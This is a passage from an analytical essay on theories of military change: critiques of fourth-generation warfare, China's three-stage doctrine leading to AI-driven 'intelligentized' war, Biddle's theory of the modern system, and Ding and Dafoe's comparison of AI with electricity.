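After September 11, 2001, proponents spoke with more confidence. In *Wars Without Countries*, published in The American Conservative, Lind wrote that the 1989 article had "predicted" stateless enemies who moved freely within American society. He added that an al-Qaeda internet magazine had since published an article about the theory. The magazine's article is evidence that the theory was influential, but not that it was correct.

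### How the two guesses fared

Offering two guesses makes a later success less impressive. If the guesses were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of looking right by 2001, the chance that at least one would was 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent.

Even so, the idea-driven guess described al-Qaeda well in several respects. The group had a religious base that crossed borders, it bypassed the American military, and nineteen of its men used the openness of American airports to kill nearly 3,000 people. The insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan closely fit Hammes's definition, because insurgents with homemade bombs made the wars too long and costly for American voters without defeating American forces in a major battle.

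Other parts of "The Changing Face of War: Into the Fourth Generation" (1989) failed. The paper predicted that airfields and large headquarters would become rare, but the United States ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan from huge bases such as Balad and Bagram. Its idea of a group with no interest in a state fits the Taliban poorly, since they had governed most of Afghanistan before 2001 and fought to do so again. Its technology-driven guess was right about remotely piloted aircraft, which American forces used heavily to find and strike targets, but directed-energy weapons played almost no part. The United States also had better technology than the Taliban and did not get the outcome it wanted in Afghanistan.

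The return of large wars between states counts against the version Lind chose. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set two governments, with uniformed armies and mobilized populations, against each other along a continuous front. The technology-driven guess fits that war better, since cheap drones both scout and strike, but Lind and his co-authors also expected in 1989 that mass would stop being an overwhelming factor.

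A defender can answer that such wars remain rare. Overton counts 43 civil conflicts and no wars between states in 1993, and 53 civil conflicts and three wars between states in 2021. About 95 percent of the conflicts in 2021 were therefore civil. But anyone who had predicted "no change" in 1993 would have got this right without a theory of generations, and a count of wars gives a small insurgency the same weight as an invasion. Nofi also explains the decline of conventional war between states more simply, as the result of more connected economies and more destructive weapons, neither of which requires citizens to lose faith in their governments.

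### Echevarria's critique

The historian Antulio Echevarria, then director of research at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, made the most thorough attack on the theory. In *Fourth-Generation War and Other Myths* (2005), he argued that the armed forces should drop it altogether.

Echevarria objected first to the history. Insurgency goes back to antiquity, so it cannot be the successor to firepower and maneuver. Clausewitz lectured Prussian officers on guerrilla war in 1810 and 1811, and T. E. Lawrence later called it one-third military and two-thirds political. Attacking an enemy's will is not new either. At Verdun in 1916, the Germans aimed to persuade the French that continuing was not worth the losses, which is nearly Hammes's definition of fourth-generation war. Echevarria thought the change was that globalization let insurgents and terrorists travel, communicate and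 raise money more easily.

He also found a flaw in the sequence. Massed manpower, firepower and maneuver are methods of fighting, but insurgency is a type of war that can use any of them. If the sequence of methods continued, he argued, the next step after maneuver would be small, fast, networked forces. Hammes and Lind both rejected this approach, known as network-centric warfare.

The most damaging charge was that proponents kept reinventing the theory. Echevarria counted three versions: loose speculation about high-technology terrorists in 1989, van Creveld's argument about the state in the mid-1990s, and an explanation of al-Qaeda after 2001. He thought the proponents had come to care more about showing that they had foreseen the future than about understanding the enemy. Terrorists had used box cutters and mobile phones, not directed-energy weapons. In the 1989 version, small groups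 worked to collapse an enemy's society from within, but Hamas and Hezbollah had grown strong by running clinics and schools for their own supporters.

### The replies

Within months, Lind replied in *The Ugly* that Echevarria had taken his definition of the fourth generation from Hammes, who was wrong to reduce it to insurgency. Lind considered the state's crisis of legitimacy central to the theory and complained that Echevarria had not discussed it. Wilson, who co-wrote the 1989 article, made the same complaint about Hammes in 2015 in *DoD defends itself against dangerous new ideas about 4GW* (the usual abbreviation for fourth-generation warfare). He also saw the rise of the Islamic State as a sign that Washington still did not understand the theory.

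The complaint about definitions is partly fair. But in 1994 Lind, Schmitt and Wilson had called Hammes's first article on the subject "particularly thoughtful" and agreed with his general description of fourth-generation tactics and strategy, though they wanted to go further. Echevarria did discuss the state. He argued that the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement from which Lind dates the state's monopoly on war, gave some 300 German and central European princes control of their territories but gave no one a monopoly. He also pointed out that states still sheltered, financed and hunted terrorists. But Lind was right that Echevarria said little about whether citizens were withdrawing their loyalty from the state.

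The military historian Sayen, in *4GW*, gave the most useful reply because he conceded the most. He agreed that non-state fighters are ancient, but argued that states crushed them after 1648 and that they were now coming back. In his account, the fourth generation is defined by who fights and why, so a militia with tanks would still belong to it. As evidence, he observed that nearly all wars of the previous 15 years had a state on at most one side, and he ended by saying that time would tell.

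### Can a revised theory fail?

Revising a theory after a war is reasonable if the new version makes a prediction that a later war could contradict. Calling the September 11 attacks a fourth-generation operation was not such a prediction, because the attacks had already happened. Hammes's definition is also hard to contradict, since an insurgency that wins has broken the enemy's will, and one that loses can be said to have used the method badly.

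The argument about legitimacy is testable because it implies that people will stop fighting for their states. Some later events support it. Iraqi soldiers abandoned Mosul to a much smaller Islamic State force in 2014, and the Afghan army collapsed in August 2021 although it was larger and better equipped than the Taliban. Other evidence contradicts it. The Marine Corps has not split. The Islamic State tried to become a state itself, and by 2019 Iraqi and Syrian forces with foreign air support had taken all its territory in the two countries. Hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians joined their country's forces in 2022.

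Lind and his co-authors expected states to weaken both in the West and in countries where the state's hold "was never strong". The evidence since 1994 supports this mainly for the second group, where many people had given their first loyalty to a clan, tribe or religious community long before anyone proposed a fourth generation of warfare.

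## China's official three-stage doctrine

Lind and the Tofflers had to win military readers for their theories, but in China the Communist Party's leaders decide which form of war the country should prepare for. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), plan, train and buy equipment accordingly. The PLA got the idea of revolutions in military affairs from Soviet and American writers, and China's leaders have since attached dates to it.

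### What the three stages mean

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organization RAND, describe the stages as layers. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization connects those weapons and collects data from them. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. For example, an artillery unit mechanizes when it replaces towed guns with self-propelled ones. It informatizes when the guns send their positions and ammunition levels over a network, and it begins to intelligentize when software works out which gun should fire at which target.

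According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and its definitions remained "purposefully vague".

Chinese officers base the sequence on a theory of history, which the Japanese defense researcher Iida pieced together in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, mainly from articles in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University argue that science produces new weapons, which change how armies organize and fight, and eventually the form of war itself. In their account, gunpowder transformed the infantry and cavalry of its day, steam power led to mechanized war, and AI will bring the next change. Li Minghai, at the same university, starts from the economy,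 as the Tofflers did. In this version, farming societies fought with swords and spears, industrial societies fought with firearms, tanks and aircraft, and societies that use AI to do the brain's calculating will fight intelligentized wars.

Li Shijiang's group gives firearms their own age, while Li Minghai places them in the industrial era, which began centuries after soldiers first used them. In Li Shijiang's account, new organization follows from new weapons, whereas Krepinevich treated reorganization as a separate step that an army could fail to take.

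Iida found nobody in this debate who thought AI would have only a minor effect on war, but agreement in an official newspaper is weak evidence that a theory is true. The writers disagreed about how abrupt the change would be. Li Shijiang and Li Minghai expected a sharp break. An engineer at a state electronics company expected AI to change informatized war gradually, and two instructors at an army college called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war.

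Iida traces the disagreement to different expectations about AI. Intelligentized war will be a different kind of war if AI soon replaces or surpasses human intelligence, but it will be informatized war with better tools if AI improves slowly and remains an assistant. Few other stage theories are this clear about what a break between stages depends on.

### How the official stage changed

The party uses its military strategic guidelines to tell the PLA what kind of war to expect. Burke, Gunness and colleagues, in *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, also a RAND study, trace the guidelines' wording from 1956 onward. The PLA had aimed to mechanize since the 1950s, and the Gulf War shifted its attention to information. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, and his strategists concluded that America's networked precision strikes were a revolution in military affairs and that China was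 not ready to face them in a war over Taiwan. In 1993 Jiang ordered the PLA to prepare for local wars under "modern, high-tech conditions". Missiles, aircraft and ships took priority, and the ground forces continued to shrink.

Jiang added the word "informatized" in 1999, and his successor, Hu Jintao, issued guidelines on "local wars under informatized conditions" in 2004. In 2015 Xi Jinping shortened the phrase to "informatized local wars". Burke and colleagues think this change was important because it recast information from a condition the PLA had to cope with to the main means of fighting.

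Intelligentization followed within five years. The government's 2019 white paper described it as approaching, and Xi added it to the PLA's guidelines at a Politburo study session in July 2020. The party's proposal for the next five-year plan, published that November, called for the "integrated development" of all three stages. On November 26 the defense ministry declared mechanization "basically accomplished".

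The timing suggests that officials made the announcement more to meet a deadline than to report a measurement. The government had set 2020 as the target year in 2015, and as late as July 2019 it officially considered the task unfinished, as Pekingnology points out. Less than three weeks before the ministry's announcement, Wu Zhizhong of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that China's mechanized and informatized development was "not sufficient". In November 2020 Creators Syndicate cited a report that some units had data links and electronic warfare equipment while others were still replacing towed artillery.

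The National Defense University also revised *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers, in August 2020. In the postscript, the editors gave the shift from informatization to intelligentization as one reason for a new edition. The American scholar Joel Wuthnow compared it with the 2017 edition in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. The new edition was only ten pages longer, and its one new chapter was about joint logistics. The editors still wrote of "informationized local wars", but thought their intelligentized features were "steadily more apparent", and they added intelligentized equipment to the listed needs of most services. Wuthnow judged that the book was not a fundamental rethinking of Chinese strategy.

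### Why the stages now run together

Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the party commission that commands the PLA, explained the new approach in *People's Daily* in November 2020. He wrote that the PLA should stop moving gradually from one stage to the next and develop all three at once, with mechanization as the base, informatization in the lead and intelligentization as the direction.

Chinese officials and officers gave three reasons:

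- Foreign armies were already adopting AI, so the PLA could not wait until it had finished informatizing.
- AI could solve problems that the earlier stages had created. *PLA Daily* wrote in December 2020 that weapons were becoming too complex to control easily, and that networks produced masses of data in which true and false reports were mixed.
- China could catch up faster. Wu thought it lagged less in this revolution than in earlier ones, which Western countries had led. Chai and Hsieh, in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, call this a "window of opportunity" to close the gap with the United States.

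*PLA Daily* also argued that the three stages already coexisted. The war in Syria involved cheap pickup trucks and homemade rockets as well as stealth aircraft and cruise missiles.

This argument undermines much of the claim that the stages follow one another in order. If three forms of war can share one battlefield, a new form does not replace an old one, and the sequence becomes a ranking of technologies from low to high. It also weakens the claim of an abrupt break between stages, because no particular war marks the end of informatized fighting. Like the Tofflers' "wave formation", a mixture of stages can describe almost any war.

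However, the stages still have a technical order, because AI needs data and much of a military's data comes from networked sensors and weapons. An army that pursues intelligentization before its networks are ready will have too little data to train its AI systems. PLA engineers report this problem.

### What the doctrine predicts

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, the Japanese colonel Takagi (2025) read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 (36 percent) dealt with military AI, including 40 on decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on operations against an enemy's thinking and 10 on commanders' picture of the battlefield.

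**Faster decisions.** The PLA wants to shorten the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In 2025, two officers of an air defense brigade proposed assigning strikes much as a dispatcher assigns orders. Commanders would publish a list of targets in real time instead of choosing an aircraft or a missile battery in advance. Software would estimate how much damage each available weapon could do, assign the strikes and coordinate the firing.

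PLA writers disagree about how much to leave to AI. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences would let it command the fastest tactical actions, such as missile defense, and take over part of campaign planning. Humans would still decide whether to start or end combat and whether to use weapons that could cause mass casualties. One article in Takagi's survey described three phases in which AI first advises commanders, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions during combat. Li Minghai thought AI might one day make strategic decisions without human involvement.

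Many PLA writers expect people to command from the rear while unmanned systems do most of the fighting. They are especially interested in swarms, large groups of cheap drones that coordinate with each other. A swarm can lose many members and still complete its mission, and the enemy may have to use expensive missiles to stop it. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to equal crewed ones in number and later become the "main actors" in war.

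**Contests over cognition.** PLA writers also predict more operations in the "cognitive domain", meaning the perceptions, judgment and will of enemy commanders, soldiers and citizens. Takagi found that some compared information to ammunition. An army would study each group's online behavior, as advertisers do, and send it the messages most likely to sway it, including deepfakes. Lind and Hammes had expected future wars to target an enemy's will in a similar way, though without AI.

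None of these three predictions has a date. The forecast about unmanned systems comes closest to being testable, because people could count the systems on each side. But its proponents didn't say what to count, so a $500 quadcopter and a fighter jet might each count as one.

### Goals, plans and purchases

The dates in the doctrine apply to the PLA's own progress. The Chinese site Marxism Research Network calls the current goals a "three-step" strategy linking 2027, 2035 and mid-century. The 2021–25 five-year plan tied the development of all three stages to the PLA's centenary in 2027 (Sharda 2026).

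| Date | Official goal | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mechanization "basically" achieved | Count the units that still lacked modern vehicles and guns, once someone defined "basically" |
| 2027 | Faster, integrated development of all three stages | Compare the pace with earlier years, though the goal sets no level to reach |
| 2035 | Modernization basically complete | Check against a list of what a modern force must have, if the party published one |
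| Mid-century | World-class forces | Compare the PLA with the American military, though only a war would settle the matter |

Creators Syndicate described the goal for 2027 as full mechanization and informatization. If so, "basically accomplished" had left some mechanization still to do.

Yuan (2026) notes that the PLA treats intelligentization as a pillar of its 2035 milestone. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) describes the 2026–30 five-year plan, which China adopted in March 2026, as the last major planning cycle before that date. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the plan prioritizes the transition to intelligentized warfare, emphasizing AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. The plan also calls for improving the "green channels" meant to speed civilian technology into military use. In *New Five-Year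 Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang argues that the government would not still need such measures if years of earlier efforts to bring civilian firms into military programs had worked.

The doctrine has affected both organization and purchases. In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA had set up to combine cyber, space and electronic warfare, and created an Information Support Force to run the PLA's networks. Unmanned units marched in the military parade of September 2025. Researchers at CSET have collected thousands of the PLA's public requests for bids from 2023 and 2024, and *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) describes a rapid push to bring AI into the armed forces.

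Requests for bids show what the PLA wants but not what it has. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA's forces have adopted AI. Wang and colleagues found plenty of reports that PLA units used AI in warehouses, teaching and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of using it for faster combat decisions and cooperating swarms.

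Their review covered publications from January 2024 to July 2025. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, which could fly in formation and divide up tasks. The tests show progress, but not how a swarm would cope with an enemy that jams its signals and shoots down its drones.

### Doubts inside the PLA

PLA writers discuss AI's weaknesses openly, and Takagi found that their worries resemble those of American writers. They worry that unmanned weapons could escape human control or malfunction because of faulty training data. They also worry that fighting could move faster than political leaders can make decisions, so that a crisis escalates without anyone intending it.

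Several articles explain why success in civilian AI may not carry over to war. Many systems that recognize images or speech learned from huge amounts of data that people had labeled correctly. But data from reconnaissance and intercepted messages has no labels, and the enemy distorts it with camouflage and false signals.

Wang and colleagues found the same concern in the more than 100 articles they reviewed. Engineers lack underwater data and records of complex air combat, and propose simulated data and methods that need fewer examples. Other PLA writers warn of "information cocoons", in which commanders consider only the options their software presents. Some worry about invented facts in AI output, hidden backdoors in software, and attacks on computing centers and power plants.

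PLA writers also worry about the officers who would use these systems. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables": some officers struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. AI might help these officers, but those who cannot judge a situation may also fail to recognize a bad recommendation.

The two studies differ on one point. Takagi read the theory pages of a newspaper and found articles from 2023 about escalation and loss of control. Wang and colleagues found little on either subject, but they relied heavily on engineering journals and often had access only to abstracts. They add that the PLA may discuss sensitive subjects in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts. So the difference does not show that the PLA has stopped worrying about escalation.

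Takagi argues that the PLA continues despite these doubts because it expects AI to create new forms of war in which old problems disappear. One *PLA Daily* article gave the example of London, which once had 300,000 horses and a serious manure problem that ended when cars replaced carriages. The comparison does not resolve the worry about data because, unlike the manure, false signals are sent deliberately by an enemy, who will keep sending them for as long as they work.

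PLA writers also repeat the idea that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. This is the strongest form of the claim of advantage. Takagi thinks the PLA knows it may be overestimating AI. He compares the risk to the theory, popular among some strategists in the 1920s, that bombing alone could win wars. The Second World War did not support that theory.

### A forecast or a way to steer the PLA?

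There is good evidence that the leadership uses the doctrine to direct a very large organization. Burke and colleagues write that every change of party leader requires an update to military theory, so a new stage is partly a political product. *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) appeared in the navy's newspaper as part of a series that taught sailors about intelligent warfare and Xi's instructions to develop unmanned forces. Since March 2026, new regulations have set annual plans for work on military theory and standards for its contribution to combat effectiveness. Tang reads repeated calls to modernize military theory as a sign that the leadership is dissatisfied with the results.

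PLA writers also cite foreign wars as evidence for the doctrine. In 2020 Wu wrote that drone attacks in the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia might be a sign of the coming era, although human operators flew Azerbaijan's best-known drones. The journalist Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary said the war in Iran had "validated" military AI and urged the PLA to adopt it faster.

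Other evidence suggests that the leaders also believe the forecast. Jiang changed the guidelines in 1993 because he had watched an American campaign and feared facing one like it. He then changed what the PLA bought. Changes of leader alone do not explain when the guidelines changed, since Jiang revised them again in 1999 and Xi added intelligentization eight years after taking power. Officers disagree in print about how fast AI will improve, which suggests they care whether the forecast is right.

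The two views are compatible because the doctrine both sets goals for the PLA to reach by 2027, 2035 and mid-century and forecasts that war will take a new form. Meeting the goals would not confirm the forecast. In 2035 the PLA could have AI in every headquarters and still find that artillery shells and infantry decide its wars, or that a less automated enemy can fool its software.

The PLA defines military theory as knowledge that comes from military practice and must be validated by it. But China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its officers study other countries' wars. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, an Indian analysis from January 2026, argues that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around this lack of experience.

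*PLA Daily* has published an argument that AI might learn to predict future wars without human experience of war, much as the program AlphaZero became the best Go player by playing millions of games against itself, without studying human games. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate exactly, while a simulation of war contains only what its designers thought to include. The PLA also has not fought a major war recently that it could check the simulation against.

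## The case for continuity and for slow change

Chinese officers, Krepinevich and the Tofflers disagree about what moves war from one stage to the next, but all expect a coming stage to change how armies win. The American political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks armies have won land battles in much the same way since 1918. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who study the politics of technology, expect AI to change war greatly, but over decades and mainly through uses other than weapons. Several historians and strategists make the more basic objection that people draw the lines between stages only in hindsight.

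### How armies survive modern weapons

Biddle's article *The Past as Prologue* (1998) discussed theories of future warfare, and his book *Military Power* (2004) set out his own. The theory covers large land wars in which armies try to take or hold territory. It starts from a belief that RMA theorists share, that weapons have grown steadily deadlier since about 1900. By 1914, artillery and machine guns had made it suicidal to advance in crowds over open ground. In Biddle's view, later weapons have only increased the distance at which exposed soldiers die.

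A weapon's theoretical lethality is the damage it would do to people and vehicles in plain view. Armies learned during the First World War to stay out of plain view, and Biddle calls their methods the modern system. In an attack, the methods fit together roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers spread out so that one shell hits few of them, and they move through ditches, woods and buildings that hide or shield them.
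2. Where they must cross open ground, some of them fire at the defenders to keep them from aiming while the others move. Soldiers call this suppression.
3. Small units pick their own routes, because a large formation can't fit behind one hedge and a distant commander can't see where the next cover is.
4. Infantry, tanks and artillery protect each other. Infantry clear out hidden antitank teams, tanks destroy machine guns, and artillery keeps the remaining defenders down.
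5. Senior commanders gather their forces at one point, hold the rest of the front thinly, and keep reserves ready to exploit a gap.

Defenders hide and disperse too. They spread their positions several miles deep and counterattack with reserves once the attackers have tired and moved beyond the range of their own artillery.

These methods reduce the effect of a new weapon because a soldier's risk is roughly the chance of being exposed multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills an exposed soldier. Suppose a weapon kills 10 percent of exposed soldiers. An army that exposes 80 percent of its soldiers loses 8 percent of its force, and an army that exposes 5 percent loses 0.5 percent. If a new weapon kills 40 percent of exposed soldiers, the losses rise to 32 percent and 2 percent. Both have quadrupled, but only the first army is near collapse, and the second can still recover some of its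 safety by spreading out further. The numbers are invented, but Biddle expects this pattern.

He wrote in a 2023 Military Times article that artillery caused about two casualties per hundred rounds fired in the First World War and about three in the Second, although armies had by then gained better fuses and radios to direct their fire. He sees the war in Ukraine as a continuation of that slow trend. The measure is crude, because gunners fire many shells only to make the enemy take cover.

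### When one army fails to adapt

The modern system is hard to learn. Junior leaders need long training before they can make their own decisions, and a ruler who fears a coup may not want officers who can. Defending in depth also means letting the enemy take some territory at first, which governments dislike. Many armies have therefore bought modern weapons without learning how to survive an enemy's.

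Biddle draws two predictions from this. When both armies use the modern system, new weapons change the outcome of battles surprisingly little. When only one does, the other suffers more with every improvement in weapons, because it remains fully exposed to them. So the gap in real power between skilled and unskilled armies should keep growing.

Biddle attributes the one-sided result of the 1991 Gulf War to advanced weapons meeting an army that had plenty of modern equipment and handled it badly. Before the war, American analysts estimated their own side's losses using computer models, historical analogy and professional judgment. The closest estimate was more than twice the real figure, the next closest was six times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Biddle thinks such estimates fail because analysts count troops and weapons but pay much less attention to how an army will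 use them. He argues that the same error leads analysts to underrate poorly equipped but skillful armies, such as North Vietnam's between 1965 and 1972.

Many proponents of the RMA gave the weapons most of the credit for the 1991 victory. The two sides disagree about how the same American weapons would have done against a skilled enemy, a case that did not occur in 1991. Operation Goodwood, one of Biddle's historical cases, is a partial substitute. In July 1944 Britain sent three armored divisions, behind a massive air bombardment, against a deep German defense near Caen. The attack stalled, and in three days Britain lost more than a third of its armor on the continent. Superior numbers and air power were not enough against defenders who used depth and reserves well.

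Biddle's theory, like the theory of fourth-generation warfare, risks becoming impossible to disprove. This happens if analysts infer from an army's defeat that it lacked the modern system. They can avoid the problem by judging the army's training, positions and tactics before the fighting starts. The theory would then fail if one skilled army quickly destroyed another with a new technology. This would be most likely if sensors became so good that dispersed soldiers under cover could no longer hide.

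### Six overestimated technologies

The retired Marine colonel Greenwood writes in *What Military Revolution?* that Biddle's *Military Power* also lists six inventions whose effect on war was overestimated by military thinkers of the day. The table compares some of their expectations with later events.

| Technology | What enthusiasts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Explosives so terrible that states would stop fighting | Other high explosives made artillery deadlier, and wars grew larger |
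| Machine gun | One gunner would replace many riflemen, so armies would shrink | Machine guns stopped massed infantry attacks, and armies grew |
| Torpedo | Small, cheap boats would drive battleships from the sea | Navies answered with destroyers and quick-firing guns, but submarines later used torpedoes to devastate merchant shipping |
| Airplane | Air forces would make armies and navies secondary | Aircraft ended the battleship's dominance, but armies still had to take ground |
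| Strategic bombing | Bombed civilians would force their governments to surrender | Germany fought on until Allied armies occupied it |
| Atom bomb | Armies would become obsolete, or war impossible | No state has used one in war since 1945, and conventional wars continued |

The machine gun fits Biddle's description best. Richard Gatling hoped his gun would reduce the size of armies, and *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning Some of the Wrong Lessons*, in HKS Student Policy Review, compares him with observers who now expect drones and AI to make war radically smaller. Gatling made the same mistake again in 1891, when he predicted that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world.

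Enthusiasts for the torpedo and the airplane erred mainly by expecting change too soon. Aircraft carriers displaced battleships less than forty years after the first powered flight, so someone who predicted this in 1910 would have seemed wrong in 1920 but right in 1942. Biddle's six cases also can't show how often forecasters overestimate a new technology, because he chose them as examples of overestimation. Underestimates are easy to find too. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented dozens of electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever" (quoted in Ding and Dafoe 2021, an early draft of their paper on electricity).

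The atom bomb is the most doubtful entry. The defense scholar Mitchell describes its role in warfare since 1945 as latent rather than direct. Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied armies in Western Europe, later wrote that every other development he had been studying seemed minor beside the bomb, but he was wrong if he meant that it would replace other weapons in battle.

But a weapon can matter greatly without being fired. According to *Signs of a Revolution* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, people have regarded every non-nuclear war since the bomb appeared as a "limited war." No two nuclear-armed states have fought an all-out war with each other, and the bomb led Ogarkov to turn to conventional precision weapons. Its use may also have helped end the war with Japan, which surrendered in August 1945 without an invasion, days after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. Historians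 still dispute which mattered more.

Other causes, such as trade and alliances, may have helped prevent a third world war. But even a modest share of the credit would make nuclear weapons more important than anything that has changed battlefield tactics. Biddle's theory does not cover this effect, because it explains the outcomes of land battles, and nuclear weapons matter most by deterring wars. The modern system also could not protect a country from nuclear attack, since cities cannot disperse or take cover. The theory therefore gives little reason to doubt that a new technology could transform war by making some wars too dangerous to fight.

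### Electricity as a model for AI

In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe expect slow change, based on economists' findings about a few inventions with unusually broad uses. They classify AI as a general-purpose technology. Michael Horowitz had done the same in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), comparing AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank.

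A general-purpose technology keeps improving for a long time, has many different uses in many fields, and delivers its full benefit only after people have changed other things to suit it. Screws lack the second property because nearly every industry uses them, but only to fasten things. Aircraft engines also have too few uses. Ding and Dafoe note that general-purpose technologies often lead to a word ending in "-ization", such as computerization. The Chinese term "intelligentization" follows this pattern.

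Factory electrification shows why a new technology can take decades to raise productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained very little. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them redesign the factory around the flow of work. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power installed in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, but productivity surged only in the 1920s, four decades after the first practical generators and light bulbs. Ding and Dafoe's draft cites a study of five countries that questioned whether electrification made manufacturing more productive, though they prefer newer research that found a general gain.

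They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armies in the same gradual way, through three routes.

Armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. Few of these uses looked decisive alone, but together they made possible the *Dreadnought* of 1906, which relied on electrical instruments and communications to aim its heavy guns as a single system at long range. Krepinevich treats the ship as the end of one naval revolution, while Ding and Dafoe treat it as one product of a much wider change.

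Electricity's largest effects on war came through communications rather than the weapons that some people had predicted. In 1896 one publication predicted electric rays that would revolutionize war, and in 1911 the magazine *Technical World* imagined that by 1950 electrical forces would have made guns as obsolete as the bow and arrow. The rays never appeared, but British codebreakers read German naval and diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the First World War. Rumors of a German "death ray" persisted into the 1930s, when Britain's Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about the idea. He dismissed it and suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft, which led to British radar.

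Electrified factories could mass-produce weapons. American factories made more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe do not isolate electricity's share of this output, and the United States also had a larger population and far more oil. Even so, most stage theories have a gap here, because their proponents, apart from the Tofflers, have usually paid more attention to technology's effects on the battlefield than to its effects on weapons factories.

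The 2021 draft gives dates for two military uses of electricity, and for each use it covers one service that adopted it early and one that adopted it late.

| Use | First equipped | First used in war | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio on ships | 1900, British fleet | Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05 | 1914, when Britain had a patchy global network |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with very poor results | 1938, German air force |
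| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s, British navy | First World War | 1914, when half of Britain's battle fleet had centrally directed firing |
| Electrically powered guns for armies | 1950s, American minigun | Vietnam War | 1960s, when the United States bought 10,000 miniguns |

Navies took about 26 years to adopt radio widely after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the first air force took 50. Part of the delay was organizational. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would let people on shore interfere with how they commanded their ships. Skilled people were also scarce. Before the First World War, a sergeant-electrician in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

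The dates are weaker evidence of a long delay than the table suggests. At least 15 of the 50 years counted for aircraft radio passed before the first aircraft flew in 1903. The minigun is a poor marker of when armies adopted electricity, since they had relied on the electric telegraph long before. Ding and Dafoe themselves credit the telegraph, in their draft, with helping Prussia mobilize quickly against France in 1870, before the dynamo had found industrial use. As with Lind's generations, the length of the interval depends heavily on the starting date.

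This uncertainty also affects their forecast for AI. They date the current wave of AI to breakthroughs in the early 2010s and suggest that, if it follows electricity's timeline, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They contrast this with influential articles that expect AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years. If the count starts in 2012, the 26 years that navies took to adopt radio would end in 2038, and the 50 years for aircraft radio would end in 2062. The earlier date falls within the range they criticize as too soon.

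The comparison may also fail because, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, some AI systems can act autonomously, which electricity could not. Electricity spread slowly because engineers had to redesign factories, invent matching machines and train electricians. If AI can do much of the equivalent work itself, the delay could be much shorter. Ding and Dafoe's theory would still explain why some delay occurs, but electricity's delay would be a poor guide to how long AI's will last.

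### Who benefits from a slow change

Horowitz thought that militaries around the world might quickly acquire AI if civilian companies kept leading its development, and that this could narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. He noted that the cost of computing power could be an obstacle. Ding and Dafoe answer that obtaining a technology is much easier than using it throughout an organization, just as buying one generator is easier than electrifying an army.

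They test this by comparing Britain and Russia. The Russian navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat, against Japan in 1904, and the Russian military had paid for electrical research and training. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, bought key components abroad, and did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. In August 1914 German forces captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers at Tannenberg. One of the two Russian armies in the campaign had only 25 telephones, and the Germans learned its marching orders because Russian operators lacked the knowledge to encrypt their messages properly.

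Poverty or a backward military culture might explain all this without any theory of electricity. So Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia did much better with these. In 1912 it launched the first submarine designed to lay mines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and one class of Russian submarines sank eight in 1916 and 1917. A small group of capable engineers was enough to build good submarines, whereas electrifying an army required skilled people throughout the economy.

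The comparison is ingenious, but it involves only two countries, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of relying on a single case. Submarines also depended partly on electricity, since they ran underwater on batteries and electric motors. A strong electrical industry did not guarantee good results either, since Germany had one and the British still read its messages.

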